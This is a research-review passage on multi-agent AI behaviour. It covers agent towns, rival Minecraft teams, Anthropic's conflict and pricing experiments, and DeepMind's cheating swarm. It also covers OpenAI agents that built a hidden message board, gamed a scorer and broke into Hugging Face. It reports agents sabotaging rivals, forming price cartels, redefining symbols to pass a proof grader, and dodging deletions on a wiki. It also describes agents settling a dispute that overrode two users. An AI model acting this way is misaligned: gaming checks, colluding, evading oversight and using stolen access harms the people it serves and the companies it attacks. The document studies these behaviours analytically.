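The mixed town had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. Grok's crime rate fell from 4.6% in its own town to 0.4% in the mixed town, and Gemini's fell from 5.3% to 4.2%. The rates for GPT-5-mini and Claude rose slightly. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", meaning that an agent's behaviour moves towards the norms of the population around it.

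The agents' roles could explain part of the change. In the Grok town, Grok played all ten roles. Its conflict mediator and resource strategist were both fighting within 90 minutes of the first punch. In the mixed town, Gemini played those two roles and the behaviour analyst, while Grok played the scientist, the architect and the intelligence specialist. Grok's average could have fallen because it no longer played the more combative roles. A better test would compare the same three roles in both towns.

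Claude's increase comes from one agent, Kade, which had committed no crimes in the Claude town. On the tenth day in the mixed town, after Flora had twice burned down Kade's home and the shared library, Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. Kade's message mentioned the fires, which is good evidence that Flora's actions influenced Kade. But retaliating against an arsonist is different from adopting its norms, and Kade committed no crimes against anyone else.

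After most of the agents in the mixed town had died, the survivors planned to add a new agent called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal as implemented, and Kade and another Claude agent, Lovely, published a letter welcoming Lux as a fourth member who would make the group more resistant to failures, but Lux never appeared. Agents made no such effort in the towns that lost nobody or in those that died out. A shrinking group may therefore try to recruit, but one town is too little evidence to conclude that such groups generally do.

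Lovely also cited a paper by Kade and three others in a statistical study of the town. Akkil and colleagues describe the pair as a self-organised research programme. The citation is evidence of coordination through shared records, but it does not show that the two agents favoured each other over outsiders, as members of a coalition would.

The agents labelled their relationships with terms such as "collaborator" and "rival". Akkil and colleagues report these labels as totals, so readers cannot tell whether groups merged, split or exchanged members. The platform can stage sudden shortages and other shocks, but the study did not compare towns with and without them. Fires, thefts and deaths in the town changed conditions during a run, as did weather and outside news, but the weather and news followed the same schedule in every town.

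### Who decides what counts as cooperation?

In *TerraLingua*, an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the logs and tagged social behaviour such as altruism, aggression and coalition formation, then checked its tags against the logs. The differences in aggression between conditions therefore depend on its judgement, although counts of energy taken are a more direct check.

Akkil and colleagues counted crimes from the agents' use of tools, but chose the overall label for each town themselves. The labels do not always fit the definitions given for them. They classified the GPT-5-mini town as "dysfunction without governance", a category that requires an intact population, although everyone in it had died. They also called the Claude town's government deliberative, although on their scale, approval above 85% counts as rubber-stamping.

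To detect deception, they used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge and checked its accusations against each town's records. The records confirmed only 12 of its 28 accusations in the mixed town and 5 of 16 in the Gemini town. The rest were wrong or impossible to verify. In some cases, the judge mistook truthful reports of theft or arson for fabrications. It did better in the Claude town, where records confirmed 18 cases of agents falsely claiming to have no credits, the most of any town. The other 11 accusations there concerned experiments in which agents deliberately spread false claims.

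An AI judge's report of a coalition needs the same kind of check. An agent's promise to collaborate is weak evidence by itself, but researchers could use a log to see whether the agent later gave energy to its partners and refused it to others who needed it just as much.

### Rival teams in Minecraft

The Tom's Hardware article *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes less formal trials by researchers at Y Combinator and Olam Labs. They gave a colony of 50 GPT-6.1 Sol agents three hours to build a civilisation. Zombies killed many of the agents on the first night, though death carried little penalty. The colony abandoned many of its ambitious plans, and the survivors became cautious and bureaucratic. For example, four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal.

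The threat changed during this run, unlike the food rules in *TerraLingua*. There was no similar colony without zombies for comparison, so it is unclear whether the attack made the agents cautious or they would have stalled anyway. The account mentions no mergers, splits or changes of allegiance.

The researchers also had ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents play against ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents in Bed Wars, where each team defends its base and attacks the other's. The GPT agents used more aggressive and elaborate strategies. When a software bug stopped agents from breaking blocks, the GPT agents found workarounds and shared them with teammates, while several Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible. This sharing was coordination, but the researchers had assigned the teams and given them opposing goals.

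In the strategy game Mindustry, the GPT team won six games out of seven. Two equally good teams would produce a result at least that one-sided about one time in eight. The researchers' impression was that the GPT agents worked like a hive, while the Claude agents had one leader and made decisions more democratically. The account mentions no AI judge. Since each team used a single model, its members may also have acted alike without coordinating. Teams that mixed models would help separate the effect of belonging to a team from the effect of sharing a model. Letting agents change sides would show whether any did so when their team began to lose.

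## Conflict, truce and factions in laboratory swarms

The Minecraft teams fought because researchers had told them to. Agents can also come into conflict without being told about an opponent, if their instructions are incompatible. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes such a conflict, along with pricing games and other tests in which copies of a Claude model interacted. Three weeks later, Google DeepMind published a case study of 100 agents that split over cheating.

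### Three languages for one project

Each episode of Anthropic's conflict experiment involved three copies of one model, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine ran a project's server program, written in Python, and each agent had instructions to rewrite it in a different language: Rust, Go or TypeScript. The agents did not know about one another at first, and their administrator rights let them shut other users out. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and observed each for four hours.

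All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage their rivals while protecting their own work. They disabled one another's accounts, ran programs that kept shutting down a rival's software, and disguised their own programs as harmless ones or as another agent's. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four types:

- force, where one agent locked the others out
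- passivity, where all but one agent refused to continue
- truce, where all three agreed on a resolution, by standing down or in some other way
- no settlement within the four hours

Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the more capable Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly reached some kind of settlement within two hours. Of the 120 episodes with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce.

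### What ended the fighting

Agents made peace when they realised the others were following conflicting instructions and not simply hostile. They apologised in the notes attached to their code, removed their hostile programs, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity while it had behaved badly.

Anthropic suspects that a truce depends partly on whether a model considers what the others are thinking and how they will react. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this. The agents' messages make this explanation plausible, but the experiment did not vary what the agents knew about each other. If agents were told at the start that each had its own legitimate instructions and they still fought, misunderstanding could not be the whole explanation.

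More capable models were not always less forceful. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by locking the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. These episodes count as truces, so the 98% figure describes how conflicts ended, not how peacefully the agents behaved before that. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks can also take forceful action sooner.

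A hypothetical calculation shows why more skilled agents might be more likely to choose force. Suppose an agent gains 1 if its language wins and 0 otherwise, and a fair contest would give each of the three agents a one-in-three chance of winning. If trying to lock out the others succeeds with probability $q$ and otherwise leads to endless conflict, the expected gain from trying is $q$. An agent that cares only about its task should then choose force whenever $q$ exceeds 1/3, and a more skilled agent has a higher $q$.

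But such an agent would never let its rivals back in, since that would cut its expected payoff from 1 to 1/3. The Mythos agents that did so were evidently considering something besides the task. One Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the others' access but worried about harming "real colleagues". Skill may therefore make it easier for a model to use force, while its other dispositions determine whether it does so or gives up what it has won.

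The calculation may also explain why Anthropic's account mentions no pair of agents that allied against the third. In the computing-budget example, partners could divide the credit for a test run. Here, two agents that shut out the third would still have disagreed about the language, so they would have gained little from an alliance.

### An agreement that overrode two users

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the dispute with a tournament. They compared how well the program performed in each language and agreed that the winner would take over the project. In one episode, the Rust agent privately expected to win and looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others. It also reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents gave up their tasks.

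The commentary *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) discusses a truce that left two of the three users without what they had asked for. The agents had settled this among themselves. Asking a person to decide, as agents did in other truces, would have ended the fighting without taking the decision away from the users.

Surprisingly, the losers kept the agreement, although nothing forced them to and they could not expect to benefit from future dealings with the winner. In game-theoretic models of agreements without an enforcer, parties keep their promises because they expect such benefits. The losers' training may have inclined them to accept a result that looked fair. The agents did coordinate, since they proposed terms and acted on them, but they were not a coalition in the sense used here, because the experiment included no outside agent for them to treat differently.

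Other work suggests that giving each user a separate agent causes problems even when the users' tasks aren't designed to conflict. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings, such as a shared budget and a group food order. In all four, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. A designated leader and clear priorities helped agents that shared a budget.

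According to the commentary on Anthropic's experiment, the researchers created the conflict and granted the administrator rights, tested only Claude models, and released no formal paper or code. The 98% figure therefore cannot show how often agents in ordinary use would fight or make peace. Truces may also be easier between copies of one model, which are likely to find the same compromise reasonable. A team of one Mythos 5 agent and two Opus 4.6 agents would be a harder test.

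The experiment also does not show how an established group responds to new environmental stress, because the agents' instructions were incompatible from the start. It had no matching episodes in which all three agents had the same target language, so it is unclear how much of the hostility came from incompatible goals and how much from finding unknown users on the same machine.

### Sellers that stopped competing

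The ability to agree is less welcome in a market. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers offer the same product and buyers choose the cheapest. Each agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and aimed to maximise its own profit. If the game lasted only one round, sellers would have reason to undercut any rival charging more than 10, so competition should drive the price down to about 10.

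With a private channel, the agents began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one proposed dividing the market among the sellers, and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

As in the shock-sharing example, the threat of future losses can hold such an agreement together. Suppose $n$ sellers divide a total profit of 1 per round at the agreed price. A seller that undercuts the others takes nearly all of it once, after which everyone charges 10 and earns nothing. With a discount factor of $\delta$, keeping to the agreement is better if

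$$\frac{1}{n(1-\delta)}\ge1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta\ge1-\frac1n.$$

To maintain a cartel, three sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.67, and eight need at least 0.875. Larger cartels should therefore be harder to maintain, although Anthropic does not report separate results by number of sellers.

When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but identical prices alone are weak evidence of it. Perfect competition would also produce identical prices, close to 10, and copies of one model might choose the same price without looking at the board. Prices well above 10 would rule out ordinary competition. An experimenter could rule out coincidence by changing one seller's listed price and seeing whether the others followed.

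Training also appears to affect how readily agents form cartels. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson recounts that Claude agents formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a test of competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this to training in business tasks and in resistance to hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that material out of Opus 4.8's training. Anderson sees a difficult trade-off, because developers want agents that can settle a dispute over a codebase but won't fix prices, and training that makes an agent harder to exploit may also make it less willing to give up its goal.

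### Copies that defect together

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better in any single round by defecting, but all of them do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. Anthropic's agents could communicate while playing such a game, but they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

Someone who saw only the moves might think an alliance had broken up. Chance alone would rarely produce this pattern. If four agents each had an independent 10% chance of defecting in a given round, all four would defect together about once in 10,000 rounds. Anthropic attributes the result to the similarity of the copies, which would make it correlated behaviour. But the agents could also talk, so ruling out an agreement to defect would require reading their messages.

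Anthropic saw the same uniformity in harmless choices. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their separate copies of the code the same name. In another test, agents had to build something impressive, and more than half chose one of two types of program, even though they could have discussed their plans.

Agents can also make a shortage far worse by reacting to it in similar ways, even when no rival groups are involved. Agents that shared a system with limited bandwidth, and had no other way to coordinate, flooded it with automatic requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests.

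Newer models sometimes avoided conflict by working separately. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, but the typical agent hardly touched files that others had written. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high completion rate with substantial sharing of files. A low rate of conflict can therefore mean either that agents have learned to cooperate or that they have stopped working together.

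### One hundred mathematicians and a faulty grader

Copies of the same model can behave differently. In September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, they wanted to study how a large group of agents collaborates and had not planned to test for cheating.

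The 100 agents all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to tbreak, they had different mathematical personas but shared a core prompt that presented them as peers at a scientific conference. Their task was to prove 71 conjectures in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The conjectures ranged from easy exercises to unsolved problems. The prompt warned that the system would detect any attempt to bypass verification and give it no credit.

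The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library. When the automatic grader accepted a proof, the system added it to the library and closed that problem to the other agents.

The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had legitimately solved 37 problems. An agent called prover-theta then got stuck and found a flaw in the grader, which checked that the text of a conjecture was unchanged but not that its symbols kept their usual meaning. An agent could therefore redefine the symbols to make the statement trivially true, much as one could "prove" that all swans are white by defining "white" to include every colour.

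The library then published the false proofs alongside the genuine ones. Agents looking for useful techniques worked out the trick, copied it, and later spread it further through private messages. Within 27 minutes, false proofs had filled all 34 remaining places, a rate of one every 48 seconds, compared with one genuine solution every 92 seconds before.

### Who cheated and who objected

The researchers divided the agents into four groups. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, gives the fullest summary of what each group did.

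| Group | Agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Ignored the rule and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5 | Hesitated or refused at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to cheat and challenged the false proofs |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working on genuine proofs |

The 14% cheating rate includes many agents that never faced the choice. Of the 38 that knew about the flaw, 14 (37%) used it to cheat and 24 opposed it.

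Five agents changed sides. Among them, Prover-mu was deterred by the penalty until it saw false proofs enter the library and decided that the warning was a bluff. Prover-zeta recorded an ethical dilemma but cheated faster as fewer problems remained. Prover-nu tried to compete with genuine mathematics and gave up after cheaters repeatedly beat it to the problems.

The whistleblowers also took different approaches. Prover-beta checked the library, warned three other agents privately, filed complaints and stopped proving theorems in protest. Prover-rho confirmed that the trick worked but did not submit a false proof. It posted a public warning, reported the flaw and quit. Prover-phi asked the organisers to cancel the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems, but it had also guessed that the exercise was a test, so its behaviour is weaker evidence of what an agent would do if it believed nobody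 was testing it.

The camps overlapped somewhat. Some converts, including prover-zeta, reported the flaw and suggested repairs while also exploiting it, so a partition that assigns each agent to a single camp cannot represent their behavior.

tbreak describes the whistleblowers as a faction, but the published examples only partly support this. They show coordination, since agents warned one another and responded to what they found in the library. They do not show that the 24 agents agreed on a common plan or helped one another in ways they refused to help the cheaters. Many could have discovered the false proofs separately and objected for the same reason. The conference setting may also have prompted them to imitate the way scientists respond to fraud.

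There is even less reason to call the cheaters a coalition. Only the first agent to submit a proof got credit, so the cheaters were competing with each other for the same problems. Some shared templates, but the library would have published their method even if they had wanted to keep it secret. A log of when each agent first saw a false proof, who warned it and whom it then helped would make the distinction much clearer.

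### The shrinking supply of problems

The division coincided with two kinds of scarcity. Fewer easy problems were left, and The Indian Express reports that the cheating began when agents reached more difficult conjectures. The cheating then used up the remaining problems, which put pressure on agents still working honestly.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly an honest agent's chances fell. Suppose cheaters claimed the 34 problems at a steady rate and in random order, and a genuine proof took 15 minutes. An agent that began a proof at the start of the 27 minutes would have had a 44% chance of finishing before a cheater claimed its problem. If it began ten minutes later, on a problem that was still open, its chance would have been 12%. Agents that cheated in response would have reduced everyone else's chances further.

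The messages from prover-zeta and prover-nu fit this explanation, but prover-mu's reasoning suggests another cause, which is that cheating had gone unpunished. Scarcity and the lack of punishment developed over the same few minutes, so it is impossible to tell from this run how much each contributed. The 24 whistleblowers also saw the problems disappearing and did not cheat, so scarcity alone was not enough to make an agent change sides. Scarcity also does not explain why they protested, since their complaints were about the false proofs.

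The researchers did not vary the supply of problems. Separating the two causes would take four versions of the experiment, varying whether problems stay open or close after the first accepted proof and whether false proofs earn credit or visibly lose it. If converts appeared mainly when problems closed, even when false proofs lost their credit, that would be good evidence that scarcity was the cause.

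The detailed figures come from one run of one swarm. The Next Web and tbreak both report that the same division appeared in other independent runs, so it is less likely to have been a chance result. But repeated runs under the same conditions cannot show which condition caused the division.

### Open channels and graduated sanctions

Paglieri and colleagues argue that fixing a grader's flaws one by one would never end. They propose managing the shared library as a commons, drawing on Elinor Ostrom's research into how communities look after shared resources. Agents would have a say in the rules, ways to resolve disputes, and open channels that people could monitor. Sanctions would start small and increase with repeated violations.

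They argue for open channels because agents denied a legitimate way to communicate may build a hidden one, as OpenAI's agents did before the Hugging Face attack. The whistleblowers could also detect the fraud only because they could read the false proofs. But other agents learned to cheat from the same library, and its openness did not save any of the 34 problems. DeepMind did not compare this swarm with one that lacked a library, so it is uncertain whether open channels did more good than harm.

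Part of the trouble was that the library automatically published any proof the grader accepted. This made a false proof look approved, and prover-mu took it as evidence that the rule was empty. Designers could keep the message board open but hold back new proofs until they passed a second, independent check. The agents also had a channel for reporting problems to the organisers, but the researchers read the complaints only after the run, when they were less useful.

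More whistleblowers would not necessarily have helped. In *Modelling the Impact of Organization Structure and Whistle Blowers* (2017), a simulation of corruption in a human organisation, whistleblowers could prevent widespread corruption once they made up more than 5% of staff. Whistleblowers made up 24% of DeepMind's swarm, but they could not remove a false proof or penalise the agent that submitted it.

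Graduated sanctions would give agents that power, which they could misuse. Anthropic's agents could exclude one another and used this ability to attack each other. In a mathematics swarm, a cheater might challenge an honest proof to reopen the problem and claim it. Sanctions would be safer if they were easy to reverse and required evidence that another agent could check, and if only people could exclude an agent permanently.

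Collective decisions would also be difficult, because most of the swarm did not know what was happening. If a sanction needed 51 votes out of 100, the 24 whistleblowers would have had to persuade at least 27 others. Another Anthropic experiment suggests this could be hard. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and individual members held the decisive evidence. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A false proof should be easier to expose than a mistaken opinion, since any agent can test it, but the whistleblowers had less than half an hour to get others to look.

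Even a well-informed vote can have bad results. The agents in Anthropic's tournament followed a procedure they had all accepted, and two users still lost what they had asked for. Agents might also vote to tolerate false proofs if cheating benefited most of them. DeepMind's proposal would therefore need some rules the agents could not change, such as requiring proofs to be genuine.

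## The OpenAI agents' message board of July 2026

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 built their own message board, although OpenAI had intended to keep them isolated from one another. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reconstructed the episode from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' private reasoning (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

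### A request for help

On July 7, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. About 95% of the agents involved in the later attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness could not lead to the flag. The test's developers put the share at 30% to 40%. According to MINT Lab's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), however, OpenAI reported that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Both figures can be right if models sometimes obtained flags in unintended ways.

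Agents that got stuck searched a shared store of software packages for a way to cheat, and noticed traces of other agents there. One of them, which named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, concluded that the task was impossible. Late on July 8, it left a request for ideas where other agents might see it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and within six hours, 76 had posted 1,953. Other agents had started a separate board about five hours before PHASEONE10841's, but the newer board soon became far more popular.

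The agents quickly worked out a general way to produce the flags. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag by illegitimate means, because they expected the scorer to fail it. Much of the organisation that followed was an attempt to deal with this expected check. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

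### From task teams to joint projects

In most early messages, agents asked for help or offered it. Agents with the same task called one another "exact duplicates" and sometimes formed "exact task teams" to solve it or cheat on it.

On the morning of July 9, a second agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget, which let it work longer before its run ended. PHASEONE10841 sent the new agent a file of findings so that it could take over the research. The successor then organised larger projects in which dozens or hundreds of agents, with many different tasks, looked for a general way to fool the scorer. By July 10, these projects accounted for most of the messages.

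An agent could work on its own task and help with several projects, so dividing this population into non-overlapping groups describes it poorly. The task teams also did not simply merge into one large group.

The successor reasoned that it should delegate instead of owning everything, and complained of "too many duplicate efforts". It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on July 9 and fell to about 5% by July 11. Some agents became project owners and passed parts of the work to others, while some became recruiters and looked for volunteers.

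The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the successor. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%. Delegation gave the successor a wide reach, but most of the sampled agents had no recorded link to it. The board was busiest on July 11, when the successor was sending the smallest share of assignments, so the collective did not depend on one leader.

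### Rules and quarrels

The agents developed rules for shared work. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to block a proposal, or STOP to end an activity. Shared files often had an owner, and only the owner was supposed to change them.

One file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because the rules allowed only one agent to write to that location. The teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. This is clear evidence of coordination, because the teammate adjusted its actions to a rule, a precedent and the owner's silence.

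Other attempts worked less well. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto it. Another found its files overwritten despite a HOLD and suspected a "reckless or malign" agent. These were disputes over shared property between agents that wanted the same result. Wijk and colleagues describe no rival faction with a different goal.

New conventions also spread unevenly. On July 9, one agent created a mailbox for replies, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent found the main list too crowded and apparently reinvented the mailbox. This time a few agents working on the same task adopted it, and others copied them. In the earlier shock-sharing model, each extra member makes coordination harder. Mailboxes made it easier because an agent no longer had to search the whole board for a reply.

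By July 13, agents were worried about impersonation, since anyone could post under any name. One agent had posted under another's name by mistake. At least 19 agents adopted cryptographic signatures, which let readers check that messages came from the same sender, and sent 429 signed messages that day. One agent considered verifying a signature but acted on the message without doing so.

### Runs given up for the group

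Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. Recruiters looked especially for agents with little budget left and asked them to try experiments that might end their runs. In an early case, an agent called 53927 volunteered, promised to report back and was never heard from again. Within ten minutes, other agents warned everyone not to repeat the test.

Poisoned agents believed they had little to lose. Suppose an agent has a probability $p$ of passing if it continues its own work, and an experiment would raise the chance of each of $n$ other agents by $b$. If it values another agent's success at a fraction $w$ of its own, it should volunteer when

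$$w\,n\,b>p.$$

If the experiment raises 300 other agents' chances of passing by one percentage point each, it produces three extra passes on average. An agent with a 50% chance of passing would volunteer only if $w$ exceeded 1/6. A poisoned agent that put its own chance at 3% would volunteer if $w$ exceeded 1/100. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show that such sacrifices do not require much loyalty.

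The agents often reasoned in similar ways. One worried about wasting its very large remaining budget, but decided that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". Another promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. A third agent reminded it that it was poisoned and that the result could save hundreds. The delaying agent's later reasoning suggests that it went ahead, but the investigators did not confirm this.

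Agents with more to lose could be less willing to run these experiments on themselves. The agent that first proposed one of the experiments prepared to do so, but withdrew minutes before submitting its task because the risk seemed too high. Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit trades, in which one agent helped another in return for the same help. They also noticed no free-riding, although most agents preferred work relevant to their own tasks.

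### The turn to Hugging Face

On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials, and others hoped to use them to find records that would show how the scorer worked. Early the next morning, the same agent gained access to some of the company's data, and another posted a way to repeat this. The share of agents on the board that took part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%.

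More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours quickly joined the attack, so most of the roughly 700 attackers were existing members that had changed projects. Because other projects continued at a lower level, this was a realignment rather than a merger.

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents identify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive.

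| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most of these agents seem to have joined without anyone telling them to, because they saw the same opportunity, so that part of the convergence could be correlated behaviour. But after joining, they often specialised in separate "lanes", and a few coordinators assigned the work.

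Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but few stopped because of it. One decided that the activity was malicious and did not take part. Another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked on the board for permission to email a researcher who controlled a private dataset, and complied when another agent vetoed the email as social engineering. The group's rules could therefore sometimes restrain its members.

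A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none did. The whistleblowers in DeepMind's swarm had a channel for complaints, but some of OpenAI's agents noted that they had no obvious way to report anything. They did not look for one, and some treated the board itself as the proper authority.

The collective loosely meets this report's definition of a coalition. Its members coordinated for a joint benefit, and they generally respected one another's holds and ownership while breaking into outsiders' systems. But they also helped almost any agent that found the board, so other agents could easily join.

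### After the coordinators disappeared

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but no agents had been discussing a shared deadline, so the researchers suspect that an outside process ended the runs. The eleven agents they identified as the attack's main coordinators had all stopped by early that day.

Activity fell sharply. The attack had revealed little about the scorer. On July 13, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Some noticed that their credentials no longer worked, and one posted on the board that its line of work was dead.

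The group lost members but did not split, since no one left to form a separate group. In fusion-fission models, such a collapse can happen by chance, but here the transcripts show that many runs ended together. They cannot show whether losing the coordinators did more damage than losing so many ordinary members at once. A new coordinator was active by July 13, which suggests that the group could replace lost coordinators if enough members remained.

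Some of the collective's habits also outlasted its members. After the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, another set of agents found the board and began signing messages the same way.

### What the investigators could see

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and had the right to remove confidential material, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly, or run new tests on the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident.

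The records of who wrote what are fairly complete. The investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly sampled messages to the exact action that produced them, and they estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of the board's activity.

Interpreting those records was harder. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. These copies made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, so they may have exaggerated how well the collective worked together. The investigators had no time to closely check the motives listed in the table. They also searched every transcript for large joint projects and team structures, but had time to use little of the resulting analysis. The message count is therefore more reliable than any general claim about how sophisticated the organisation was.

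### Did stress bring the agents together?

Impossible tasks are the form of stress most likely to have started the board. PHASEONE10841 asked for help after concluding that it could not succeed alone, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. But the investigators' main set of transcripts includes only agents that interacted with the board, so there is no comparison group of agents that had impossible tasks and did not use the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and 30% had impossible tasks, that would be 6,000, five times as many as joined. An impossible task was therefore probably not enough by itself, and an agent also had to find the others.

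An agent whose budget had nearly run out had less to lose by volunteering for an experiment and more reason to pass on what it knew. However, the successor could organise large projects only because it had a large budget. If every agent had been equally short of time, the board might have remained a place to ask questions.

System resets cannot explain how the board began, because it was already busy when agents first reported a reset there on July 9. Resets restored agents to an earlier state and erased some of their memory, which gave them a reason to keep notes on the board and build a shared warning system. Two large waves of resets came around midnight, a few hours before the turn to Hugging Face. Despite that timing, participation jumped after an agent posted a way into Hugging Face's data, which suggests that the realignment came from a new opportunity rather than from hardship.

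The agents shared a goal, which explains much of their cooperation without reference to stress. A general way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent, and one agent could have used it without reducing the benefit to others. Agents therefore had no reason to exclude newcomers. In DeepMind's swarm, by contrast, only the first agent to prove a conjecture received credit.

Sharing the same model probably helped the agents too. They understood cryptic messages from strangers almost immediately, perhaps because the sender and reader were copies working on similar tasks. This similarity could also explain why different agents invented mailboxes independently. It cannot fully explain why some agents issued assignments and vetoes and others obeyed them.

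Training agents to work together may explain that obedience. OpenAI says it keeps most agents isolated during training and testing, but sometimes lets them delegate work to other agents, which can then communicate. An agent trained to accept tasks from a legitimate coordinator might also accept one from a stranger on a message board. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes this training was important in making agents defer to one another. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this, although one researcher suggested the same explanation to them.

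Stress therefore seems more likely to explain why agents looked for help than why they stayed, took orders and attacked another company. An experiment could separate the effects of stress and teamwork training by giving a board to two versions of a model, one with the training and one without. Half the agents of each version would get solvable tasks, and the other half impossible ones. If the trained agents accepted as many assignments from strangers with solvable tasks as with impossible ones, impossible tasks would not be the main cause of their obedience.

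### A message board on a German wiki

Independent researchers later reported an earlier case on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German website for programmers. According to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*, agents began editing the site on May 11 and by mid-June were leaving one another answers to timed web-search questions. ECO's *Agentes de IA ligados à OpenAI transformaram site alemão num fórum clandestino* (2026), citing Reuters, reports more than 15,000 edits.

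For five days, the site's administrator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400. The agents noticed that he was deleting pages in alphabetical order and gave some pages names beginning with "ZZZ". They also replaced the front page with their own links, and the administrator restored it nine times. The deletions threatened the agents' channel of communication, and the agents adapted it instead of abandoning it. The published accounts do not show whether the agents agreed on this response or each found it separately.

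The agents' identity is less certain than in the Hugging Face case. About half the accounts used names that seemed to refer to OpenAI, and much of the traffic came from Microsoft servers that OpenAI sometimes uses. Gulf News reported that OpenAI had not confirmed the connection, and ECO reported that OpenAI denied any link with the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers soon found more such sites. If the researchers are right about the agents' origin, a board can form without impossible tasks, and a time limit and a place to leave answers may be enough.

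### Useful cooperation and collusion

Hammond and colleagues warned in 2025 that groups of agents could develop dangerous capabilities or goals that no single member had. In their terms, the July episode was mainly collusion, since the agents cooperated where OpenAI wanted them to work alone. It also included miscoordination, such as duplicated work and overwritten files. Conflict between agents with different goals was rare.

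Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that safety tests on single agents may not predict how a group will behave. The self-sacrificing experiments support this, because only a group can learn from an experiment that ends the run of the agent conducting it. The evidence on skill is more mixed. Anthropic found that groups of agents discovered about as many software weaknesses as single agents given the same amount of computation. Anderson replies that real attacks probably benefit more from coordination, for instance because many agents can act before defenders respond.

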